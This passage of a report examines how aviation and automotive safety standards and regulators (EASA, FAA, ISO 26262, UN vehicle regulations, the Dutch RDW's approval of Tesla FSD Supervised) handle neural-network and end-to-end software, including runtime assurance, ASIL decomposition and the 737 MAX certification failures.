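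The first issue also covers only supervised learning, in which developers train the model on examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It therefore excludes, even at level D, any planner trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), which is one of the main ways to build a learned planner.

Publication of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. In mid-2025, EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year. By August the committee had moved the date to June 2026 and was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In October 2026 the working group's page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December. A report on what reinforcement learning would need is due in June 2027, but it will be a gap analysis rather than a standard.

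### EASA writes the rules first

Without waiting for the committee, EASA has published a concept paper on machine learning, which sets objectives that the agency can already apply to individual projects. The paper reached Issue 2 in March 2024. It classifies AI by how much is left to the human. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, gives the current version of the scale. Level 0 systems process information without any link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person who decides. Level 2 systems decide or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. These numbers are separate from the letters A to E.

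The concept paper's central idea is learning assurance, which does for training what DO-178C does for programming. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model will perform as required on inputs it has not seen. They define the conditions in which the model will be used, and show that the data cover those conditions and are correctly labelled. They test on data kept apart from training, measure how small disturbances change the output, and record how they produced each version. They also have to quantify how much worse the model might perform in service than in testing.

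That number is hard to obtain. Showing that the detector misses at most one runway in 100,000 images takes about 300,000 independent images without a miss, by the same arithmetic used for failure-free hours, and successive frames from one landing are not independent. Luettig and colleagues applied the framework to ADIMA and met key objectives, but they found that the concept paper lacks detail on how to satisfy its objectives. Many objectives also did not apply, because EASA wrote them for systems with a human user and ADIMA has none.

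For now, EASA accepts only models trained offline by supervised learning, and none at level A or B. It remarks in its concept paper that aviation's safety standards are pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI, which reasons from rules written by people. This suggests that such limits affect design, though EASA names no companies and gives no figures, so the effect could be small. Few regulators have said as much about how their own rules influence engineers.

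Binding rules will take longer. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposal to apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency postponed covering reinforcement learning and knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI. A second proposal, promised for 2026, is meant to adapt the general framework to each branch of aviation. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that EASA had not yet answered the comments on the first proposal or published the second.

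Exploratory guidance is moving faster. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft Issue 3 of the concept paper, which covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, including operations with no human present. Comments closed on 12 August.

It is less clear what EASA has approved. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that the agency's AI programme manager said in October 2024 that its framework would allow a first Level 1 certification in 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues (2025) also expected the first approvals by the end of that year. The agency's September 2026 conference paper lists its recent AI work but mentions no such approval.

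### The FAA starts from cases

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. An applicant with a novel design negotiates an "issue paper", which records what evidence the FAA will accept for that project.

Collins, where Cofer works, went through this process with a tool that recommends a cruising altitude. The company replaced a slow algorithm with a compact neural network and deliberately picked a level D function, one where the pilot decides whether to take the advice. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results, and the two agreed on a method of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as proof that existing processes can handle a neural network. The case shows less than that, because level D demands little evidence about detailed design or code,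 so the project avoided the part of DO-178C that doesn't work for neural networks.

The two agencies also disagree about what counts as good evidence. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to write requirements for measurable properties of the model, such as its expected error, sensitivity to small input changes and behaviour outside its intended conditions, and then show that the deployed system meets them. The FAA and NASA have also supported a more abstract scheme called the Overarching Properties. Under this scheme, an applicant may propose any method that establishes that the specified behaviour is what people want, that the implementation matches it, and that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm.

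The FAA's approach seems easier for end-to-end systems to meet, since a tester can measure a model's error without knowing how the model works inside. But one of the listed properties is that the data must cover the whole range of valid inputs. That is realistic for a few numbers such as weight, altitude and wind, but not for camera images, regardless of which agency requires it.

### Collision avoidance: a network with an answer key

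Research on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows how much assurance is possible when the inputs are few and the right answers are known. The original design used a huge table, rather than a neural network, to score five options: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. To build the table, the designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a series of decisions under uncertainty, then computed the best choice for each combination of distance, angles, speeds, time to loss of vertical separation and previous advice.

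The table takes up a lot of memory for a small aircraft. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. One version uses 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units, and cuts storage from over 2 gigabytes to under 3 megabytes.

Here the table takes the place of the missing low-level requirements. Engineers know what the network should output at every point in the table, so they can measure each disagreement. The networks are also small enough that engineers can prove some of their properties mathematically. Katz and colleagues (2017) built a tool called Reluplex that checks a property over an entire region of inputs instead of at sample points. They proved, for example, that the networks they checked never output "no action" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching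 within a specified range. The tool found counterexamples to some other properties.

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, designed a hybrid to deal with such errors. Before flight, they compared the networks with the table region by region. Where they could show that the network's advice was acceptable, the aircraft uses the network. Elsewhere it uses a safety net containing the relevant parts of the original table. This takes more memory than the networks alone, but much less than the full table. An assessor has to trust the networks only in the regions where they were verified.

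This method works because the network is a compressed copy of a table engineers already trusted. The Collins tool has the same advantage, since its network replaces an existing algorithm. A runway detector has no such table to be checked against, and its input is an image with perhaps a million pixels, so engineers cannot divide the possible inputs into regions and check each one. The method could extend to planners that receive a short list of positions and speeds, which favours a modular design where a perception module produces the list. An end-to-end planner that works directly from camera images would have neither a trusted reference nor a small input space.

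### Runtime assurance

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and limit what it can do in flight. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes the standard arrangement, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller flies the aircraft in normal conditions, and a monitor switches to a simple, thoroughly verified controller while that controller can still recover the aircraft. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747. The standards body ASTM turned the idea into a standard practice, F3269, first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and later extended to aircraft in general.

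The switch has to happen early enough. Suppose a learned planner steers a drone at 20 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross. The monitor and brakes take 0.5 seconds to react, and the drone then slows by 4 metres per second every second. It needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres

to stop. The monitor must therefore take over at least 60 metres from the boundary, and earlier if the position reading may be wrong. These figures are invented, but every such monitor has to give up some space in this way.

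Under ARP4754B, if two independent parts must both fail before a catastrophe can happen, designers may develop one to level A and the other to a level no lower than C. These ordinary rules could therefore allow a level A monitor to be paired with a level C network in a function where lives are at stake. EASA is currently stricter about learned components. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency does not allow a lower level simply because the learned component is part of a larger system. That wording may leave room for a reduction based on an independent monitor, but EASA generally refuses learned components at levels A and B, so an applicant would probably meet resistance.

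Monitors have technical limits too. The drone's monitor works because satellite navigation gives it a position that does not depend on the planner. A monitor for the runway detector needs a separate source for the runway's position, such as a radio landing signal, and where a good one exists there is less need for the detector. Runtime assurance therefore suits learned control and planning better than learned perception. The fallback must also be safe. A drone can stop and hover, but an airliner cannot, so its simple controller must be able to recover from any state in which the monitor hands over control.

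### What the 737 MAX says about the regime

Each safeguard described so far depends on the hazard rating that engineers assign at the start, and on the Boeing 737 MAX that rating was wrong. The software at fault, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), had no learned component and did what its requirements specified. It moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crews lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

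Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without reproducing the sensor failure, so the test pilots faced the nose-down movement without the confusing alarms that accompanied it in the accidents. A congressional investigation found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had considered the result catastrophic. If Boeing had rated the activation as catastrophic, it could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor, because aviation's fail-safe principle does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

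The MCAS case counts against the view that separate, readable parts make a machine safe, because dividing the aircraft into parts also split up the knowledge of what MCAS could do. MCAS was a small function with a clear purpose, and any reviewer could have understood its logic. But a panel of international authorities convened by the FAA found that nobody had evaluated it as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents. Boeing had also given MCAS more power over the stabiliser during development, and some of the safety documents did not reflect the change.

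DO-178C still has value. It is meant to ensure that code meets its requirements, and on the MAX the code did. But the case weakens the assumption that limiting learned software to level C keeps it away from deadly functions. If analysts wrongly rate a deadly function as only major, a learned component at level C is allowed to perform it.

The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once per event and never overpower a pilot pulling on the control column. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. The following month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The Act also requires the FAA to check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates safety findings to a manufacturer's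 own staff, and gives it more say over who those staff are. In 2024 the agency added the ban on catastrophic single failures to its general rule for the systems of large aircraft, having previously relied on guidance.

The reform on human behaviour matters most for learned software, because the first approvals rely on a person to catch mistakes. In its conference paper, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The Collins tool is a mild case, since a pilot can ignore a poor suggestion for cruising altitude. If a pilot had to correct a learned system's errors within seconds, the system would need the kind of simulator evidence that Boeing did not have.

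## What do car safety standards ask of end-to-end driving?

An aviation authority has to accept the software evidence before an aircraft enters service, but no authority enforces the most detailed software safety standard for cars, ISO 26262 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The standard is neither an EU regulation nor a condition of vehicle approval, as the German electrical industry association ZVEI explains in *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020).

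Carmakers treat ISO 26262 as compulsory in practice. Under German product liability law, a manufacturer must pay for damage unless it can prove that it developed the product to the state of the art, and engineers usually regard full compliance with ISO 26262 as the minimum for that. ZVEI notes that, strictly, only a judge could decide whether compliance was necessary, and that companies must assume it is until then. Most contracts for car electronics also require compliance, so a supplier that ignores the standard breaches its contract. Nobody accredits the assessors who judge compliance, and the industry relies on their experience and reputation. Legal approval follows separate rules, but a manufacturer can offer its ISO 26262 work as evidence when an authority asks for a safety case.

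### From a hazard to a grade

Engineers using ISO 26262 start by imagining a malfunction in a particular driving situation. They rate its severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (survival uncertain), and the car's exposure to the situation from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high). They also rate controllability, meaning how easily the people involved could still avoid harm, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible). The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest. QM, for "quality management", ranks below A and means that ordinary good development practice is enough.

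*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) provides the examples used here and reproduces the table that converts ratings into grades. When no rating is zero, the sum of the ratings determines the grade in each of the table's 36 entries.

| S + E + C | Grade | Example of a failure at this grade |
|---|---|---|
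| 10 | ASIL D | An airbag inflates for no reason |
| 9 | ASIL C | Some kinds of unintended braking or acceleration |
| 8 | ASIL B | The brake lights fail |
| 7 | ASIL A | The rear lights fail on both sides |
| 6 or less | QM | Hands-off driving switches on by mistake in a supervised car |

Suppose a driverless car's software fails to brake for a pedestrian on a city street. The injury could be fatal (S3), the car encounters pedestrians all day (E4) and nobody is at the wheel (C3), so the sum is 10 and the grade is D. If an attentive driver could normally step in (C2), the same failure would get a C, so a supervising human lowers the grade without any change to the software.

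The grade determines how strongly the standard recommends each development method. The first edition, which Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, highly recommended independent redundant software running in parallel for ASIL D, recommended it for C, and neither encouraged nor discouraged it for A and B.

### Keeping strict and lax software apart

Software of different grades can share one computer if the maker demonstrates freedom from interference, which is similar to partitioning in aviation. ISO 26262 covers three kinds of interference: a lower-grade program might overwrite a higher-grade program's memory, use up its processor time, or corrupt the messages it depends on. The mechanism that prevents or catches this must meet the highest grade of any software on the computer. Without it, the whole system is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy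 part, which ZVEI compares to the weakest link in a chain.

The alternative is to develop everything to the highest grade, which ZVEI calls "maximum ASIL design". This needs no partitions and suits computers on which most of the software matters for safety. In principle it would also suit an end-to-end network, but the maker would have to develop the entire network to ASIL D.

### Splitting a braking requirement

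ASIL decomposition lets a maker replace one strict requirement with two that are usually less strict. According to Sari and Reuss's *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), the two requirements must be redundant, so that each could achieve the safety goal on its own, and engineers must assign them to sufficiently independent elements. If the elements are not independent enough, each keeps the original ASIL grade.

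A table from the engineering software company No Magic lists three ways to split ASIL D: C(D) with A(D), B(D) with B(D), or D(D) with QM(D). The letter in brackets is the original grade. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two parts always add up to the original grade. This is a convention about effort, and nobody has measured whether two ASIL B programs fail together as rarely as one ASIL D program fails alone.

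For example, if the requirement that the car must brake for a pedestrian in its path is graded D, the maker could split it into B(D) and B(D) by building one channel with cameras and another with radar, each on its own computer and each able to apply the brakes. The car hits the pedestrian only if both channels fail. Each team works to ASIL B, and the maker must show that the channels do not share a power supply, a software library or a blind spot. The standard calls this the analysis of dependent failures, and BSI's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the British edition of Part 9, lists it beside decomposition among the required analyses.

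Splitting the requirement into D(D) and QM(D) puts all the ASIL D work on one element. A small emergency-braking program with its own radar meets the requirement alone, at ASIL D. The other element can be a neural network of any size, developed without an ASIL grade, because the safety argument for this requirement doesn't rely on it. This appeals to a company that can't trace or fully specify its network, because only a few thousand lines of conventional code have to meet ASIL D. The company can also retrain the network without redoing that work, as long as the network can't interfere with the braking program.

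The saving depends on the checker having information that doesn't come from the network, as any runtime monitor must. The car's other safety goals include not braking hard on an empty motorway and not swerving into oncoming traffic. A network that controls the brakes and steering could do either, so the checker has to limit those commands as well. A limit on braking force is easy to write, but whether a swerve is dangerous depends on what is in the next lane. As the checker has to make more judgments like this, it becomes more like a second driving system.

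### Why one network cannot be split

An engineer can't assign redundant requirements to independent elements within a single network, because the network's functions share the same weights. Under the rule that Sari and Reuss describe, every requirement on the network therefore keeps its original grade, and the braking requirement stays at D. A second copy of the network would protect against a broken chip, but both copies would misread the same image in the same way.

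Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, tried to reproduce the split inside one model. Their design gives each type of sensor its own encoder, a sub-network that turns raw data into internal features, and merges the features in a shared space. If the camera fails, the laser scanner should still supply enough information to drive. They compare the separate encoders to the independent elements in ISO 26262, but leave verifying their independence to future work. That independence looks doubtful in their proposed implementation, which projects the laser data onto the camera image and passes the result through a single vision network. Even with separate encoders, everything after the merge would be shared.

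Salay and colleagues identified a deeper conflict in 2017. ISO 26262 describes software as a stable hierarchy of components and requires each component to be small and focused. An end-to-end network may form something like components during training, but they can change arbitrarily when developers retrain it on slightly different data. The standard also lists 34 techniques for developing individual software units, and about 40% of them, such as a rule against reusing variable names, did not apply to learned components. The researchers advised ISO to allow machine learning only inside individual components. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) showed where evidence about training data and network design could fit into the standard's documents, but it expressly excluded end-to-end driving.

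### What the later standards add

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, not how well a system performs when it works as designed. It therefore leaves out a typical failure of learned software, in which the hardware works and the code is correct but the network doesn't recognise a pedestrian against low sun. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers harm from these failures and from misuse the maker could have foreseen. Engineers look for conditions that trigger the failures, set a criterion for acceptable risk, such as being no more dangerous than a competent human driver, and turn that criterion into test targets for each type of driving scene.

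In a D(D) and QM(D) split, the ungraded half is exempt from the strict development methods of ISO 26262, but it may still require analysis under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, describe a supervised car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Its learned perception software judges whether the road is suitable. They rated mistaken activation as QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible. But the hazard still had a severity of S2 and a controllability of C2, and ISO 21448 requires further analysis whenever harm is possible and not generally controllable. They assumed for the example that the remaining risk was too high, and added a requirement for different kinds of sensing to confirm the car's location.

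ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI. It sets out a safety life cycle for a vehicle's AI components that covers data quality and robustness. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), the standard requires developers to create synthetic edge cases that expose gaps in the data and the model, but doesn't prescribe how to meet its objectives. The standards cover language models in cars less completely. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) found both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for these models, with only a few short sections in ISO/PAS 8800 on aligning a model with human values.

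UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, requires a safety case but does not prescribe a technology or a pass mark, as Radlak and colleagues note. According to UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), it covers only vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it excludes Level 2 systems.

| Standard | Main concern | Does it presuppose separate components? | Latest edition |
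|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | Largely yes, in its software methods and in decomposition | Second, 2018; third in draft |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without a malfunction | No, since it works from driving scenes, though parts make causes easier to trace | 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI | Only an identifiable AI element, which could be one large network | 2024 |
| UL 4600 | A safety case for unsupervised driving | No | Third, 2023 |

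The revision of ISO 26262 is well advanced. Work on the new Part 6, which covers software, began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The draft scope of Part 9 in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026) still includes decomposition. In October 2026 ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on Part 8, which covers supporting processes such as managing changes. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication in 2027 and named artificial intelligence among the topics the new edition needed to cover.

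### HySAFE-AI: opening up an end-to-end model

The dates above for ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 come from *HySAFE-AI*, a July 2025 case study by Pitale, Frtunikj and three other NVIDIA engineers. They wanted to know whether two classic methods of safety analysis still work on end-to-end driving. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list a system's parts, ask how each could fail and trace the consequences. In fault tree analysis (FTA), they start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

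The engineers describe modular, end-to-end and hybrid architectures but analyse only one design, before and after adding safeguards. They assembled this reference model on paper from two published systems, GAIA-2 and GenAD. An encoder compresses camera images into internal features, a generative network predicts how the scene will develop, and a small planning network produces the car's path.

Both methods did badly in their standard form. They need parts that either work or fail, but a network's internal features go wrong gradually. They also need a chain from cause to effect, which nobody can follow through millions of interacting parameters. And they assume that a system behaves consistently over time, but a network's response depends on what it has just seen. An ordinary fault tree would show the whole driving model as a single box.

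Pitale and colleagues responded by applying FMEA to each block inside the system, including the encoder and the generative network. They described typical AI failures in FMEA's usual terms. A hallucination, for example, became an "incorrect value", such as a phantom pedestrian on the road. They then scored each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the scores to get a risk number. The table gives three of their eight failures.

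| Failure | Severity × frequency × detection | Risk before | Risk after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom obstacles after engineers compress the model to fit a car's computer | 9 × 7 × 4 | 252 | 63 |
| Unfamiliar road users, such as e-scooters, missing from old training data | 9 × 6 × 4 | 216 | 54 |
| A physically impossible manoeuvre | 10 × 5 × 3 | 150 | 50 |

The main safeguards surround the model. A policy monitor estimates the network's uncertainty and whether the scene resembles its training data. A safety evaluator rejects paths that break fixed rules or the laws of physics, and an arbitrator picks the most trusted path that passes both checks. The engineers call this a fused architecture, and it resembles NVIDIA's two-stack driving product. They acknowledge that the extra computation could delay the car's reactions.

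The fall from 252 to 63 is weaker evidence than it looks. The scores are expert judgments. Severity and frequency did not change, so the whole improvement comes from setting detection to 1, the best possible score, for all eight failures before anyone had built the monitors and measured what they catch. The analysis also needed visible blocks inside the model, including a separate planning network, so a company that bought a closed model from a supplier could not repeat it.

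### Testing a driving model from outside

In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), two of the same engineers, later tested a driving model as a black box. The model, Alpamayo R1, is a network with 10 billion parameters that turns camera images into a path and a short written explanation. They degraded the images in 1,996 recorded driving clips in eight ways, using noise, fog, darkening and brightening, which gave 15,968 tests. They counted a noise level as safe if the average path error stayed within 15% of the error on clean images.

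Across all clips combined, the model tolerated noise up to a strength of 50. In four of the six kinds of scene with enough clips, including intersections and stop signals, it tolerated 70, the strongest noise tested. But failures were not mildest in the scenes where the model tolerated the most noise. In tests where the degraded images changed the model's explanation, 11.8% of stop-signal failures fell into the two worst error bands, compared with 2.9% for lane keeping, where the model tolerated only 50. An operating domain with one noise limit for all roads would not reflect this difference.

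The thresholds are fragile. When the engineers recalculated the overall limit using only clips with a labelled type of scene, strength 70 narrowly failed, with an average error of 2.214 metres against an allowance of 2.209. For stop signals and intersections, fewer than 60% of their statistical resamples supported the higher limit. The engineers also tested the model by comparing its paths with recorded ones, not by having it drive a car, and a large deviation does not always mean a crash. The method can help a maker decide where a closed model should be allowed to drive, a question covered by ISO 21448, but it cannot show how often the car would hit someone.

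### Are the standards neutral about architecture?

Under the standards as written, a developer has a good case that an end-to-end driving system can comply. An assessor judges compliance with ISO 26262 by whether the developer has achieved the standard's objectives, and ZVEI describes the detailed requirements as indicators of that. Radlak and colleagues point out that a developer may leave out a required document if it can justify the omission. The later standards depend even less on a system's internal structure.

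*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) outlines a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that accepts spoken-style instructions, without dividing the model into components. It divides the argument by function, such as rejecting a dangerous instruction, and then by situation, such as reversing, overtaking or waiting at an intersection. This shows that a safety argument can be divided into parts even if the model is end-to-end. It doesn't show that the argument would succeed, since SimLingo drives only in a simulator and no assessor has to vouch for it.

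The opposing view is that permission to use end-to-end driving is of little use without methods for showing that it is safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that ISO 26262 explicitly requires evidence for individual software components, including their safety requirements, unit tests and integration tests. Developers of end-to-end systems have to find a substitute for each of these, and the substitutes are immature. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) describes mathematical verification of end-to-end driving against real disturbances as largely unexplored. Guan and colleagues report in their survey that public evidence for end-to-end systems still consists mostly of benchmark scores.

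Both views can be right, because a standard may allow a design and still make it hard to justify. This is hardest for an end-to-end network that has to meet ASIL D alone, and much easier if an independent checker meets the strict requirement instead. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) demonstrates a related arrangement with TransFuser++, an end-to-end model that runs beside a separate safety layer. ISO 26262 therefore mainly pushes makers to add a second system outside the network, which they can do without dividing the network into perception, prediction and planning.

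## Must an automated car be modular to win approval?

None of the main approval rules for automated cars in Europe or the United States requires a modular design. But some European rules set fixed limits on what a car may do, and keeping a learned network within them can be hard. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, faced this problem when Tesla applied for approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), an end-to-end system. RDW approved the system in April 2026 under a procedure that allows exemptions for new technology.

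### Two legal routes

In the EU, a carmaker applies to one national authority, which examines the design and normally issues an approval valid in every member state. RDW, the Dutch authority, issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and their components. Many of the technical requirements come from a UN forum in Geneva. The EU uses the forum's regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to its own legislation (European Commission, 2025). Countries that apply a UN regulation recognise one another's approvals under it.

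In the US, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can investigate a car and order a recall once it is on sale. NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving and plans to include chapters on safety cases and safety management. The guidance is voluntary, and the agency is taking comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A company can therefore put an end-to-end system on American roads without first explaining the system's internal structure to a federal regulator.

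### What the UN regulations examine

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 lane keeping on motorways. It dates from June 2020 and at first applied only to slow, congested traffic. In 2022 the forum agreed to allow higher speeds and lane changes, according to SIP-adus (2022), a Japanese government research programme. Some of the requirements are formulas. When a slower car cuts in, for example, the system must avoid a collision if the other car has been visibly moving over for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision is longer than

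v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. If the difference is 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The test is the same for any architecture.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers Level 2 systems. Its introduction describes the provisions as "technologically neutral". The definitions come closest to addressing architecture where they describe electronic control systems as built from "discrete functional components such as sensors, electronic control units and actuators". These components are hardware, and a whole end-to-end network could run on one of them.

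The authority can still examine the design. The manufacturer must declare an outline of it, which helps the authority decide what to verify. Most requirements apply to the car's behaviour, but some are "difficult to verify by assessing system performance directly", and for these the regulation says the system "shall be designed to" meet them. An authority can check such a requirement by analysing the system's control strategies. This is much easier if an engineer wrote the strategy than if a network learned it, so the regulation can favour conventional software in practice even though its wording is neutral.

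Regulation 156 requires a manufacturer to have an audited process for managing software updates and to work out whether each update affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. This burden is lighter for a modular car than for an end-to-end one, because retraining an end-to-end system can affect any part of the driving. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a different approach, in which authorities would audit how a company manages its AI, including its data, training and change control. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal lists avoiding re-approval of model updates as one of the benefits.

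### The 2026 rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted rules for fully automated driving in two instruments. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries that use type approval and for those, such as the US, that don't. The other is a UN Regulation for type approval, numbered 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced*, 2026). It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the draft will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

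The lawyer Gardner (2026) describes the approach as technology-neutral and performance-based in *UN automated driving regulation*. The draft requirements are broad. Sidley quotes one that reads "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Unlike the cut-in formula, this requirement includes no number for a tester to check.

Authorities therefore rely on other evidence. They audit the company's safety management system, which is its procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility and controlling changes. The company must also submit a safety case backed by simulation, track tests and driving on public roads, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises. After release, the company must monitor the cars' performance and report the results. The European Commission has looked at warning signs that could make this monitoring useful before anyone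 is hurt. In a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The developer of an end-to-end system can produce all this evidence without dividing the network into modules. The amount of evidence needed will depend partly on the approval authority, because the UK has found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them.

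The UK has also raised the possibility of approving a driving system as a separate unit. A supplier could then sell one approved system to several carmakers without repeating the whole assessment. This would suit an end-to-end network, since the unit would be the complete driving system. The British paper warns that dividing the requirements between supplier and carmaker may be hard, that suppliers might withhold information, and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

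### Why Tesla needed exemptions

FSD Supervised is a Level 2 system that uses eight cameras and a neural network trained to imitate human driving. It can drive on motorways and city streets. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over. RDW approved it under Regulation 171 on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of testing, according to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026).

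RDW also used Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, which covers new technology that is incompatible with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain the incompatibility, describe how it will ensure at least equivalent safety, and prove this with test results. Until the EU decides, the approval applies only in the country that grants it and in any other member state that chooses to recognise it.

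*ADAS L2 developments*, by RDW officials Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), gives two reasons why end-to-end systems may not meet every requirement of Regulation 171. Such systems sometimes "cannot practically be bound by specific limits", and traditional tests are hard to repeat on them. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which sets out the company's evidence, makes a similar argument. The network chooses a path by continuous probabilistic optimisation, which Tesla considers incompatible with rules written for deterministic systems. The company requested five exemptions.

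| What Tesla wanted the car to be allowed to do | Some of Tesla's evidence |
|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres itself on motorways without asking for hands on the wheel, if it can monitor the driver visually | 99% fewer minor collisions during lane changes than in manual driving |
| Do the same on other roads | 95% fewer minor collisions during lane changes |
| Start a manoeuvre even if it has detected that the driver is inattentive | An attention warning came within the seven seconds before 2.5% of 513 million lane changes |
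| Exceed the limit on sideways acceleration | 55–75% fewer events at or above 3 m/s² than in manual driving |
| Exceed the detected speed limit to match traffic | At or below the median speed of surrounding traffic in 98% of the high-speed cases sampled |

RDW's public explanations don't list the exemptions it granted. All five requests concern what the car does, so a modular car that drove the same way would have needed the same exemptions. Ford also used Article 39 for BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

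The argument that a network can't be held to fixed limits is also only partly convincing. Tesla has since cut the maximum speed setting from 50% to 10% above the posted limit, and conventional software can enforce such a cap on any network. A cap on sideways acceleration is harder to justify, because it could stop the car from swerving around a child.

### The evidence for equal safety

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes how the agency assessed the system. RDW carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. Testing took over 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, and included busy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD Supervised against data from the most recent Tesla models without the system, which comply with EU safety rules. Its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

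New Teslas are a demanding comparison because they already have automatic emergency braking and other safety features. But Tesla says its European data for FSD Supervised come from the company's engineering fleet, while the manual driving data come from customers, so some of the difference in safety could be due to the drivers.

The European distance, 1.1 million miles, is also short. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a fleet would need 1.6 million crash-free miles just to show that it matches the US rate for reported crashes. The European data can therefore show more about frequent events, such as emergency braking, than about serious injuries.

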